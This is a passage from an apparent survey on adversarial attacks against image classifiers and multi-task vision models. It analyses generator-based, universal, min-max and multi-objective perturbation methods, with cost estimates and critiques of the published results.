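Suppose training takes S gradient evaluations, the gradient attack takes T steps per image, and one forward pass of the generator takes as much computation as g gradient evaluations of the victim. For N images, the generator needs S + N·g and the gradient attack needs N·T. The generator becomes cheaper once

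N > S / (T − g)

Baluja and Fischer give enough detail for an estimate. They trained each ImageNet generator for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, which takes 128,000 gradient evaluations of the victim. They also ran the victim forward on each unaltered image, which adds the equivalent of 64,000 more. If the generator is as large as the victim (an assumption, since their generators varied widely in size), its own training passes add the equivalent of another 128,000, and g is 0.5.

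| Gradient attack that the generator replaces | Images needed, counting only the victim's gradient evaluations in training | Images needed, counting all passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 128,000 | 640,000 |
| 10 steps | 12,800 | about 33,700 |
| 100 steps | 1,280 | about 3,200 |
| 300 steps | about 430 | about 1,070 |

The last row is the most relevant, because these generators are targeted and Wang and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks. At that setting, a generator saves enough computation to make up for its training after roughly a thousand images. Failed training runs and the search for good settings raise that number. Each trial in Baluja and Fischer's search took 1,600 steps, a quarter of a full run, so four trials took as much computation as training one finished generator.

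The generator is trained against one victim model, so the attacker has to train a new one for each new model. In the running example, attacking five models on 1,000 images with 100 steps per image takes 500,000 gradient evaluations. Training five generators of this kind would take 640,000, not counting the generators' own computation. Someone comparing models on a fixed test set of that size therefore has little reason to train generators.

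Generators make more sense when images keep arriving. Poursaeed and colleagues mention real-time settings, where the input changes constantly and an attack that takes minutes per image is too slow to use. Adversarial training is a harder case, because the victim model changes as it trains and the generator goes out of date. Baluja and Fischer suggest training a new generator whenever an old one stops working, which brings back some of the computation that generators save.

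The calculation assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. A ten-step gradient attack on an undefended classifier can fool that classifier on nearly every image, whereas several of the generators above fell well short of that. Generators can close this gap. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of seven generation-based attacks, a method called LTP, which trains the generator to change a classifier's internal features instead of its final output, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. LTP's average over 13 models and defences was 75.1%, compared with 27.7% for the plain iterative attack and 77.5% for the best gradient attack. The other six generation-based attacks averaged between 42.9% and 69.6%, so the choice of training loss matters a great deal.

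Published speeds for generators also need to be read with caution. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image for attacks on Inception-v3, but 336 milliseconds for street scenes of 1,024 by 512 pixels, using the same type of generator and graphics processor. The street scenes took 1,200 times as long, yet they had only about six times as many pixels if the Inception-v3 images were that model's usual 299 by 299. The two measurements are very unlikely to be comparable, and the shorter one looks doubtful.

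### One generator for every target class

Baluja and Fischer needed ten generators to cover ten digits, one for each digit. At 128,000 gradient evaluations per generator, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way would take 128 million evaluations. Even if each generator were as small as their smallest for ImageNet, with 3.4 million parameters, the attacker would have to store 3.4 billion parameters.

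A class-conditional generator takes an image x and a target class t and outputs G(x, t). The attacker can encode t as a list of numbers with a 1 for the target and zeros elsewhere, which the network combines with its internal features of the image. During training, the attacker draws a random target for each image and computes the loss for that target, so a single set of weights is trained on every class. After training, the attacker can switch targets by changing t and running the generator again.

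This removes almost all of the storage, but its effect on training is less clear. If the total stays at 128,000 gradient evaluations, each of the 1,000 classes gets 128 on average, which can be enough only if training on one class also helps with the others. Some of this benefit is plausible, because Poursaeed and colleagues noticed features of both the input image and the target class in their targeted perturbations. The generator could learn the image-dependent part once for all targets, but would still have to learn the class-dependent part for each one.

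Results for such a generator should cover each class separately, because some targets are much harder than others. GAP's universal perturbations reached 74.1% for "soccer ball", 63.6% for "knot" and 61.8% for "finch", but averaged 52.0% over ten random classes. An average also doesn't show how often an attacker can reach every target from the same image. Baluja and Fischer ran 1,000 digits through all ten of their generators. The generators succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, but all ten succeeded on only 283 of the digits.

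### One generator for several victims

An attacker can also train one generator against several victims that do the same task. Each altered image goes through all the victims, and training uses a weighted sum of their losses. As with any perturbation shared between models, this saves no gradient evaluations. Once trained, the generator produces one perturbation per image for all the victims in a single forward pass.

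Baluja and Fischer tried this with classifiers of handwritten digits. A generator trained against one classifier succeeded on 82.5% of images with that classifier, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% with four others. One of those four differed from the victim only in its random starting weights, yet the rate on it was 15.7%. They then trained a generator against three of the five classifiers. It succeeded against them on 93.6%, 88.1% and 82.7% of images, and most images fooled all three. With the two classifiers not used in training, the rates rose from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

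Poursaeed and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They trained a generator to output one universal perturbation for VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar designs.

| Victims in training | Fooling ratio on VGG-16 | On VGG-19 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| Both | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

Compared with training on VGG-16 alone, training on both VGG networks raised the lower of the two VGG results by half a point but lowered their average by more than a point. The fooling ratio on ResNet-152, which was not used in training, rose by about two points. Poursaeed and colleagues present this as better transfer, but the gain is small. A perturbation made for one VGG network already worked well on the other, so adding a second network so similar to the first could not help much.

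### A shared encoder with separate decoders

Guo and colleagues' Multi-Task Adversarial Attack (MTA) targets victim models that do different tasks and generates a separate perturbation for each. Its generator has a shared encoder and separate decoders, like the backbone and heads of a multi-task model, except that each decoder outputs a perturbation.

MTA starts from the generator used in GAP, which first shrinks the image, then processes it in a series of residual blocks and finally enlarges the result to the original size. The shrinking layers and the residual blocks become the shared encoder. The enlarging layers become the decoders, with a separate copy for each task. For task t, the perturbation is

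vₜ = scale(gₜ(f(aₜ)))

where f is now the encoder, gₜ is the decoder for task t, and "scale" fits the output to the budget as in GAP. The input aₜ is an image for a per-input perturbation and a fixed random pattern for a universal one.

Training adds the altered image to the victim for each task and minimises a weighted sum over the M tasks:

α₁ · (−log L₁) + α₂ · (−log L₂) + … + α_M · (−log L_M)

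Here Lₜ is the victim's loss on task t for one image, and each term is averaged over the training images. Guo and colleagues gave every task the same weight, 1/M. Minimising −log Lₜ raises the victim's loss. Each decoder learns only from its own task, while the encoder receives gradients from all of them.

The logarithm keeps a task with large loss values from dominating the encoder's training. Suppose a depth-estimation loss is 2 and a segmentation loss is 0.2, and an update raises both by 10%. The losses rise by 0.2 and 0.02, so a plain sum counts the depth increase ten times as much. Their logarithms both rise by about 0.095. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the depth loss by 100 and give it even more weight in a plain sum. It would only add a constant to the logarithm, which has no effect on the gradient.

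The gradient of log L is ∇L/L, so dividing by the loss removes its scale. It also gives less weight to tasks whose loss is already high, which shifts training towards tasks where the attack is still weak. Attacks that use one perturbation for several tasks have a similar imbalance and need their own ways of balancing the gradients.

Within a classification task, the logarithm also shifts training towards images the victim still classifies correctly. When the victim gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that label's score has size 0.01. At a probability of 1%, it has size 0.99. Without the logarithm, training therefore focuses almost entirely on images the victim already misclassifies. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the loss, which changes the two sizes to about 1.0 and 0.2. GAP uses the same logarithm for a single task, where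 this effect is the only one that matters.

Guo and colleagues report that the logarithm was important for performance because it reduced how much some tasks dominated others. Their main results don't include a run without it, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Results on three sources of photographs

The first experiments used Office-31, which has 4,110 images of objects in 31 categories. Guo and colleagues treated its three sources as separate tasks: product pictures from Amazon (A), photographs from a digital SLR camera (D) and webcam photographs (W). Each task had its own classifier, with accuracies of 78.72%, 98.30% and 91.49% before the attack. All three tasks use the same labels, so they differ only in the source of their images.

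The comparison was with GAP, which needs a separate generator for each task. The table gives average fooling ratios for non-targeted attacks and, for targeted ones, the share of images that the victim assigned to the target, "bike helmet". The budgets are presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, as in GAP.

| Perturbation | Budget | GAP, separate generators | MTA, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, non-targeted | 10 | 96.96% | 96.95% |
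| Universal, non-targeted | 5 | 80.72% | 88.80% |
| Per-input, non-targeted | 10 | 95.32% | 95.94% |
| Per-input, non-targeted | 5 | 79.46% | 81.59% |
| Universal, targeted | 10 | 97.97% | 99.57% |
| Universal, targeted | 5 | 69.71% | 70.44% |
| Per-input, targeted | 10 | 90.64% | 93.19% |
| Per-input, targeted | 5 | 60.37% | 60.99% |

The average of 88.80% appears to be a mistake, because the paper's figures for the three tasks (90.21%, 91.49% and 82.13%) have a mean of 87.94%. MTA is still about seven points ahead of GAP.

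Most of that lead comes from D, where the fooling ratio rose from 75.65% to 91.49%, while A gained about two points and W about four. In the per-input results at the same budget, D rose from 65.53% to 80.43% and A by less than a point, but W fell from 90.72% to 81.30%. Without D, the average would have gone down. Guo and colleagues suggest that including W may have helped the other tasks but hurt W. This problem, known as negative transfer, is common in multi-task learning, and an attacker who cares mainly about one task may do better with a separate generator.

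Several of the other differences are too small to mean much. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/230 or 1/235, which suggests about 230 test images per task, so a one-point difference is two or three images. The paper also gives no spread over repeated training runs. The large gains on D are more convincing, though they could also be partly due to a poor training run for GAP.

Universal perturbations worked better than per-input ones here at the smaller budget, as they did for GAP on VGG-16. Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a generator learns a single pattern more easily than a different pattern for each image.

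### Results on three different outputs

The second dataset, NYUv2, is closer to the situation that motivates MTA. It consists of indoor scenes, and the victim is a single multi-task model that segments each scene into 13 categories, estimates depth, and estimates surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces). Guo and colleagues ran only non-targeted attacks, with a budget of 5.

In the next table, mean IoU measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. An attacker wants a low mean IoU and high values on the other two measures.

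| Measure | No attack | Universal, GAP | Universal, MTA | Per-input, GAP | Per-input, MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mean IoU | 18.63 | 5.19 | 5.09 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| Depth, absolute error | 0.630 | 1.641 | 1.651 | 1.851 | 1.796 |
| Surface normals, mean error in degrees | 33.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

MTA did better on seven of the nine measures in the paper for each type of perturbation, but the margins were tiny, so sharing the encoder seems to have neither helped nor harmed the attack. That is still useful because the shared generator is much smaller. On Office-31, by contrast, D gained about 15 points from sharing.

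Per-input perturbations were clearly stronger than universal ones for segmentation and depth, the reverse of the Office-31 result. Guo and colleagues think the shared inputs make per-input perturbations easier to learn. Their generator also had ten residual blocks for per-input perturbations on NYUv2 and four for universal ones, which gave it more capacity for the harder task.

Both methods in these experiments are generators. The results include no gradient attack such as PGD, so they can't show how much strength an attacker gives up by using a generator on these tasks.

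Guo and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations transfer to MTAN, a second multi-task model with a different design but trained on the same dataset. Per-input perturbations lowered its mean IoU from 21.00 to 8.84, raised its depth error from 0.637 to 1.414, and raised its surface normal error from 30.6 to 46.7 degrees. Universal perturbations lowered mean IoU to 9.89 and raised the two errors to 1.324 and 47.8 degrees.

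These drops are large, though smaller than on the original victim. Per-input perturbations removed 93% of the original victim's mean IoU and 58% of MTAN's, while universal perturbations removed 73% and 53%. Fitting the perturbation to the image therefore had much less of an advantage on MTAN. Guo and colleagues didn't run GAP in this test, so it doesn't show whether the shared encoder improves transfer.

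### What sharing the encoder saves

Separate GAP generators used 3.77 million parameters and took 342 milliseconds to produce three per-input perturbations on NYUv2, while MTA used 1.33 million parameters and took 126 milliseconds. Both savings are close to the threefold maximum for three tasks, so the shared encoder must account for almost all of MTA's parameters and running time.

The split follows from simple arithmetic if GAP's encoder and decoder are the same size as MTA's. Let E be the encoder's parameters and D the parameters of one decoder, both in millions. Then

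3(E + D) = 3.77 and E + 3D = 1.33

which gives E ≈ 1.22 and D ≈ 0.04. The same calculation for time gives about 108 milliseconds for the encoder and 6 for each decoder. The universal generators provide a check. They had 1.64 million parameters in total for GAP and 0.62 million for MTA, which gives a smaller encoder, as expected with fewer residual blocks, and again a decoder of about 0.04 million.

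The following figures for ten tasks are an extrapolation from this arithmetic, not measurements.

| Per-input perturbations | Separate generators | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks, measured | 3.77M parameters, 342 ms | 1.33M parameters, 126 ms |
| 10 tasks, extrapolated | 12.6M parameters, 1,140 ms | 1.6M parameters, 168 ms |

With ten tasks, the shared generator would be almost seven times as fast as separate generators and need about an eighth of the storage. The speedup can't exceed 19 times (114 milliseconds per task against 6), however many tasks there are. The extrapolation assumes that one encoder of the same size can serve ten tasks as well as it serves three. The drop on W suggests that even three tasks can interfere with one another.

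The timings are rough. The universal generators had fewer residual blocks than the per-input ones but took longer (384 milliseconds for GAP and 137 for MTA), so something other than the number of layers must have affected the measurements.

Sharing the encoder doesn't reduce the number of gradient evaluations during training, because each task has its own altered image, which needs its own passes through a victim model. This is true even on NYUv2, where the three tasks share one victim. Sharing saves computation only on passes through the generator.

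After training, MTA saves time only if the tasks have the same input, as on NYUv2. On Office-31, each task has its own photographs, so the encoder has to run separately for each task. MTA still saves storage there, but it takes as long as separate generators. Speed hardly matters for universal perturbations, because the attacker generates each pattern once and then only adds it to images. The difference between 384 and 137 milliseconds therefore occurs only once.

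MTA is also less suited to attacking a system that feeds one camera image to every task, because it makes a separate perturbation for each task. On NYUv2, Guo and colleagues measured segmentation on the image altered for segmentation and depth on the image altered for depth. An attacker facing such a system would have to choose one of the three images, whatever its effect on the other tasks. Adding the three perturbations together, each with a budget of 5, could change a pixel by 15, and scaling the sum back to 5 would weaken all three.

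## One perturbation for many inputs and several known models

An attacker can reuse one perturbation on many images, aim it at several models, or do both. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known method for reuse on many images, and the method needs no generator.

### Building a universal perturbation image by image

The attacker wants a perturbation δ that stays within the budget and changes the model's label on at least a chosen share of images, say 80%. The algorithm starts with δ = 0 and takes a set of images one at a time:

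1. Add δ to the image and run the model. If the label differs from the one the model gave the unaltered image, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find r, the smallest extra change that gives x + δ + r a different label.
3. Replace δ with δ + r and project the result back into the budget.

After each pass through the set, the attacker measures the fooling ratio and stops once it reaches the chosen share. Step 2 is itself a small attack, for which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used their earlier method, DeepFool. This step takes several gradient evaluations, whereas an image on which δ already fools the model needs only a forward pass. A correction for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm usually needs several passes.

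They computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 others. With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the fooling ratio on the new images ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, an older and smaller network. These ratios were at most two points lower than on the 10,000 training images. GAP's generator later reached 83.7% on VGG-16 at the same budget, compared with 78.3% for these perturbations.

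The attacker can use far fewer images. A perturbation computed from 500 images, one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that fooling a network at least half the time takes about 2,000 images.

In one test, a universal perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000 fooled the classifier CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random perturbations of the same length fooled it on only 10%. For each of many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then computed the smallest perturbation that changes its label. These perturbations mostly lie in a small set of shared directions, and a random mixture of the 100 most important directions fooled the model on 38% of new images. A change that moves one image towards a different label therefore tends to do the same to many others.

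A single model has many universal perturbations. Processing the images in a different order produced patterns that looked similar but pointed in almost perpendicular directions. This variety makes the perturbations hard to remove by retraining. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images with ten such patterns added, a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

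### What reuse costs

A perturbation that the attacker can reuse on new images without further computation has to be much larger than one made for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to fool a model on a typical ImageNet image. They get this figure by multiplying the length of the smallest per-input perturbation by the square root of the number of pixel values. A 224 by 224 image has about 150,000 values, and the square root of that is about 390, so the smallest per-input perturbation has a length of about 50. The universal perturbation was therefore about 40 times as long, and it still failed on 15% of the images.

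A simpler way to compute a universal perturbation is to run PGD on the average loss over a batch of images:

δ ← Clip(δ + α · sign(average of ∇L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)))

Each step takes one gradient evaluation per image, with no inner search for r. As in generator training, an attack that uses cross-entropy can keep optimizing against images that the model already misclassifies. Capping each image's loss prevents this, because an image at the cap no longer contributes to the gradient.

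Other successors need less data. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes two of them. One analyses how a network's internal features respond to changes in the pixels and needs only a few images. The other, fast-feature-fool, needs no images.

### Averaging losses, probabilities or scores

Now suppose the attacker has white-box access to several models and wants one perturbation per image that fools them all. As in the five-classifier example at the start, every step takes one gradient evaluation per model. The attacker has to combine the models' outputs into one quantity, and there are three obvious places to take the average:

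- after computing each model's loss;
- before the loss, using the probabilities that the models give to each label;
- earlier still, using the raw scores, or logits, from which each model computes its probabilities.

The choice affects how strongly each model influences the perturbation. For example, with two labels, model A might give the correct label a probability of 99%, while model B, which the attack has already fooled, gives it 10%. The attacker needs to lower the correct label's lead in A. With cross-entropy, each model's influence depends on the probabilities as follows.

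| What the attacker averages | Influence of A compared with B |
|---|---|
| Losses | 1 to 90 |
| Probabilities | about 1 to 9 |
| Scores | 1 to 1 |

The first row gives the sizes of the cross-entropy gradients, 0.01 for A and 0.90 for B. Averaging the probabilities multiplies each size by the model's own probability, which gives 0.0099 and 0.09. Averaging the scores produces a single joint prediction, which gives both models the same factor.

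Models with equal factors can still have unequal influence. If B's scores were ten times as large but its decisions were the same, its gradient would also be ten times as large and would dominate the average. Losses based on the difference between two scores have the same weakness.

Averaging the models' probabilities is the natural choice when the target system averages them too. It's less suitable when the attack has to fool every model. If three models choose between two labels and give the correct one probabilities of 60%, 60% and 5%, the average is about 42%. The combined system is then wrong, although two of the three models are still right.

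### The min-max attack

An attack that weights all models equally can fail against the hardest ones. In the earlier example of four digit classifiers, the attack had almost no room left to improve against two of them, but those two still accounted for half the weight. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the published version of that study, adjusts the weights while the attack runs.

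Let Fᵢ(δ) be the attack loss on model i. It is *lower* when the attack is doing better, the reverse of the loss L used so far. For M models with weights w₁ to w_M, the problem is to

minimise over δ, and maximise over w: w₁F₁(δ) + … + w_M F_M(δ) − (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/M‖²

where δ stays within the budget and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The last term penalises weights that differ from 1/M. Without it, the maximisation would put all the weight on the model with the highest loss, so the attacker would be lowering only that loss. The weight could then jump from model to model at every step, which makes the attack unstable. As γ approaches zero, only the model with the highest loss counts, while a very large γ gives the ordinary average.

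The attack alternates between two updates:

1. Keep the weights fixed and take one PGD step on the weighted sum of the losses.
2. Keep δ fixed and compute bᵢ = wᵢ + β · (Fᵢ − γ(wᵢ − 1/M)) for each model, where β is the step size for the weights. Then project b back onto weights that sum to 1.

The projection subtracts the same number μ from every bᵢ and sets any negative result to zero. The attacker chooses μ so that the results sum to 1, and can find it with a simple numerical search.

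Suppose three models have equal weights and attack losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, and β is 0.2. The penalty has no effect yet because the weights are equal. The update adds 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 to the weights, giving 0.353, 0.373 and 0.633. These sum to 1.36, so the projection subtracts 0.12 from each. The new weights are about 0.23, 0.25 and 0.51, so the third model has about half of the total influence on the next PGD step.

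The penalty affects the weights from the second update on. With γ = 3 and the same losses, the third weight rises to 0.59 and would settle at 0.63. In practice, the losses change as the perturbation improves. In the tests on digits, one hard model's weight rose to 0.45, then fell back to 0.3 once the attack on it stopped improving.

Assuming smooth losses and small enough steps, Wang and colleagues prove that the attack converges to a point where neither update can make further progress, and that the remaining gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T. This point may not give the best perturbation, because neural network losses have many local optima.

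### How much the weights help

The digits come from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images. Wang and colleagues ran each attack for 50 steps against four classifiers: a simple fully connected network (A) and three convolutional ones (B, C and D). They also tried several fixed weightings that they chose knowing which models were hardest to fool.

| Weighting | A | B | C | D | All four at once |
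|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 98.95% | 99.93% | 58.90% | 64.97% | 48.17% |
| Only C and D | 39.63% | 80.45% | 84.90% | 98.13% | 29.32% |
| Capped losses | 99.34% | 99.97% | 76.57% | 86.77% | 71.54% |
| Set by hand: 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 98.43% | 99.76% | 82.33% | 86.26% | 74.34% |
| Average final min-max weights, kept fixed | 89.42% | 99.61% | 90.72% | 89.95% | 77.84% |
| Min-max | 97.53% | 99.63% | 92.61% | 94.19% | 90.16% |

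The joint success rate rose from 48.17% to 90.16%, while the rate on A fell by less than 1.5 points. The next-to-last row uses min-max's average weights, about 0.54 for C and 0.08 for A, but keeps them fixed for every image and every step. Its joint rate is 12 points lower than that of min-max, so much of the benefit comes from adapting the weights to each image and changing them during the attack. Attacking only the two hard models did worst because the perturbation no longer fooled A.

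On CIFAR-10, joint success rose from 73.29% to 84.36%. Almost all the change came from the fully connected network, whose accuracy under attack fell from 19.69% to 7.21%. A second set of CIFAR-10 models, which combined that network with the larger VGG16, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, gave a similar gain, from 70.54% to 81.17%. The average improvement of 17.48% that Wang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is relative, not in percentage points, and is averaged over several ways of measuring the budget.

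The gains were largest at medium budgets. With a very small budget neither attack can fool every model, and with a large one equal weights are good enough.

Small datasets like these are suitable for comparing weighting rules. The attacks run on the same models with the same number of steps, and each test set has 10,000 images. If the rates come from the full test sets, sampling error is about one percentage point, far less than the differences above. Gains of this size are much less certain on large photographs with a thousand possible labels.

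Three other features of the tests limit what they show about deployed systems. None of the models had been hardened against attack. The perturbation budget for digits was 0.2 of the full pixel range (51 on the 0 to 255 scale), which is large enough to see easily. The success rates also include images that the model misclassified without an attack, and for the fully connected network these made up almost 45% of CIFAR-10 images.

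### The same attack on groups of images

Replacing "model" with "image" in the min-max problem gives a universal perturbation for a small group of images. The attack gives more weight to the images that the model still classifies correctly. Wang and colleagues divided the test images into groups and computed one perturbation for each. The table shows the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. A group counts as a success only if the perturbation fools the model on every image in it.

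| Images per group | Images, equal weights | Images, min-max | Whole groups, equal weights | Whole groups, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.76% | 92.40% | 82.56% | 85.92% |
| 4 | 89.36% | 90.04% | 63.92% | 70.40% |
| 5 | 88.74% | 88.97% | 55.20% | 63.30% |
| 10 | 85.86% | 79.07% | 22.40% | 30.80% |

With ten images per group, min-max fooled the model on every image in more groups, but on fewer individual images overall. On GoogLeNet, it raised the success rate for groups of ten only from 0.40% to 2.40%, and lowered the success rate on individual images by more than 13 percentage points. A tester who wants a universal perturbation for new images usually cares about the average success rate, so equal weights would then be better.

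### Directions that improve every attack at once

Min-max compares the models' losses. Multi-objective methods compare their gradients and look for a step that makes progress on all the models together. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, start from an established method of this kind called MGDA. It returns to losses that the attacker wants to raise, and chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

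minimise ‖w₁g₁ + … + w_M g_M‖² over w

where gᵢ is the gradient for model i and the weights again sum to 1. If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small enough step along it raises every loss. If it is zero, no small step can raise them all.

For example, if an image has two pixels and two models have loss gradients of (4, 0) and (0, 1), MGDA gives the first model a weight of 1/17 and the second 16/17. The combined gradient is about (0.24, 0.94), and a small step in this direction raises both losses by the same amount. With equal weights, the direction would be (2, 0.5), and the first loss would rise 16 times as fast as the second.

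MGDA can overcorrect for gradient dominance, so that the model with the smallest gradient determines the attack's direction instead of the one with the largest. Bui and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained models of different designs on CIFAR-10. EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, compared with between 4.29 and 7.35 for the other three, so MGDA gave EfficientNet more than half the weight. The attack fooled EfficientNet on 56.11% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37.05%, and its joint success rate was lower than with equal weights.

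Their own method, TA-MOO, also checks which models the current perturbation already fools. It adds a penalty to the MGDA problem:

sum of wᵢ² over the fooled models + (1 − total weight of the other models)² / (number of other models)

The penalty is zero when all the weight is on models the attack has not yet fooled. If the attack has already fooled two of four models and each weight is 0.25, the penalty is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, and moving weight to the other two models reduces the penalty. The original MGDA term remains, so the fooled models can keep some weight.

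| Attack with cross-entropy | Joint success, four different designs | Joint success, four ResNet18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21% | 28.17% |
| MGDA | 25.16% | 32.50% |
| PCGrad | 28.25% | 28.30% |
| CAGrad | 30.23% | 35.22% |
| TA-MOO | 38.01% | 41.01% |

PCGrad and CAGrad come from multi-task training, where they reduce interference between tasks. PCGrad changes a gradient only when it points against another one, and then removes the opposing part. It performed almost the same as equal weights, which suggests that the gradients rarely opposed each other in these tests and that their unequal sizes were the bigger problem.

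Min-max reached 35.75% on the four different designs. Across three loss functions and two datasets, TA-MOO led min-max by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Its lead over equal weights was much larger in most of those tests. Most of the improvement over equal weights therefore seems to come from focusing on the models that the attack has not yet fooled, which both methods do.

Bui and colleagues suggest why checking for success might work better than comparing losses. Within one architecture, a model with a worse loss is usually closer to failure, but with cross-entropy this didn't hold across architectures. One network can still predict the correct label at a higher loss than another network that gets it wrong, so min-max may put weight on the wrong model. The relationship did hold across architectures with the loss used by Wang and colleagues, which directly measures the correct label's lead.

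These methods also work when each objective is to fool the model on a different transformed copy of an image, such as a flipped, rotated or brightened version. With seven versions of each CIFAR-10 image, TA-MOO fooled a hardened model on all seven for 31.10% of images, compared with 30.54% for min-max, 25.98% for equal weights and 21.25% for MGDA. MGDA again concentrated on one objective, the vertically flipped copy.

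Auto-SAGA also adjusts each model's weight during the attack instead of fixing it beforehand. It attacks sets of independent networks with very different designs, such as convolutional networks, vision transformers and spiking networks.

A more recent method changes the gradients as well as their weights. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) design camouflage for vehicles using four known object detectors. For each small patch of the camouflage, they compute the inner product of every pair of the detectors' gradients, which captures the gradients' lengths and the angles between them. They use these to turn the gradients into perpendicular vectors of equal length, then add these vectors with more weight on detectors that are harder to fool. Conflict between gradients matters more when the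 attacker uses a large set of surrogates to reach an unseen model.

### The extra computation in each step

For M separate models, equal weights, min-max and TA-MOO all take M gradient evaluations per step. The differences lie in what happens afterwards.

Min-max takes negligibly more computation than equal weights. It reuses the M losses from the forward passes and adds only a projection of M numbers. With four models and 50 steps, both methods take 200 gradient evaluations per image.

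MGDA and TA-MOO have to keep the gradients separate and compute the inner product of every pair, including each gradient with itself. Five models require 15 inner products. On CIFAR-10, each one involves 3,072 pixel values and takes far less work than a pass through a network. TA-MOO then takes up to ten small steps to find the weights, starting from the weights used in the previous attack step. Memory can matter more than this extra computation, because the attacker has to store five gradients instead of one running total.

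If the models share a backbone, min-max keeps the full saving in backward passes, while MGDA and TA-MOO lose much of it because they need each gradient separately.

### When no shared perturbation exists

Separate attacks can succeed on every model even when no single perturbation within the budget fools them all. Suppose two models use only one pixel, which has a value of 100. Model A fails if the value rises above 105, and model B fails if it drops below 95. A budget of 8 is enough to fool either model separately, but no budget is enough to fool both with the same perturbation, because no value is both above 105 and below 95.

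The weighting rules fail in different ways here. Suppose each loss measures how far the pixel is from the value at which that model fails. The two gradients are equal and opposite, so equal weights and MGDA both give a combined gradient of zero, which provides no direction. Min-max minimizes the larger loss, which is lowest when the pixel stays at 100, where neither model fails. This is worse than picking one model, because min-max would move a perturbation that already fools A back towards the middle.

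Something similar may explain Bui and colleagues' results for groups of CIFAR-10 images that share a perturbation. The attacks almost never fooled the victim, a hardened ResNet18, on every image in a group. In groups of four, min-max fooled it on the largest share of individual images, 50.13% compared with 37.52% for equal weights. In groups of twenty, min-max reached only 14.73%, compared with 24.31% for equal weights and 30.12% for TA-MOO. A large group is likely to contain at least one image that no perturbation within the budget can change enough to fool the model, and min-max keeps giving weight to that image at the expense of the rest.

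A low joint success rate doesn't prove that no shared perturbation exists, because the attack may have missed it. A tester can narrow down the cause by attacking each model separately with the same budget. If one model resists when attacked alone, its robustness probably explains the failure. If all the separate attacks succeed on an image but the shared one fails, the tester can rerun the shared attack with more steps, different starting points or a slightly larger budget. If it still fails, the tester can use several perturbations, each for a smaller set of models or images, or accept one that fools most of them.

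## One perturbation for every task of a multi-task model

A multi-task model takes less computation to attack than a set of separate networks, because its tasks share a backbone. Unequal gradients remain a problem, and the imbalance is often worse between tasks than between models, because task losses have different units and ranges.

### One backward pass for all tasks

Let h be the features that the backbone computes from the image, and Lᵢ the loss of task i, which that task's head computes from h. If the attacker gives each task a weight wᵢ, the gradient of the weighted sum is

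∇ₓ(w₁L₁ + … + w_M L_M) = Jᵀ · (w₁∇ₕL₁ + … + w_M∇ₕL_M)

where J contains the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. The backbone therefore has to process only the sum in the brackets. Carrying each gradient back separately and adding afterwards would give the same result. For example, if a feature rises by 3 for each unit of a pixel's value, one task's loss rises by 2 for each unit of the feature, and another's falls by 0.5, then adding first gives 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Adding afterwards gives 6 − 1.5, which is also 4.5.

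The weights can change from step to step, as long as the attacker knows them before the backward pass starts. They can therefore depend on the losses, which come from the forward pass. In MGDA and TA-MOO, the weights depend on each task's own gradient at the pixels, which isn't possible with a shared backward pass because it returns only the weighted sum of these gradients.

The next table gives the computation per step, measured in single-task gradient evaluations. As in the first section's example, it assumes that the backbone accounts for 90% of a single-task network and that forward and backward passes take equally long.

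| Tasks | Separate networks | Shared backbone, one backward pass | Shared backbone, one backward pass per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 6.0 |

Many multi-task models share only part of the backbone. In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked models whose tasks share some early layers and then branch. Three independent networks had 63.83 million parameters in total, compared with 21.28 million for a model that shared the whole backbone. Sharing three of the five blocks of layers reduced the total only to 61.13 million, because most of the parameters are in the later blocks. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation an attack can share.

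### Three simple attacks

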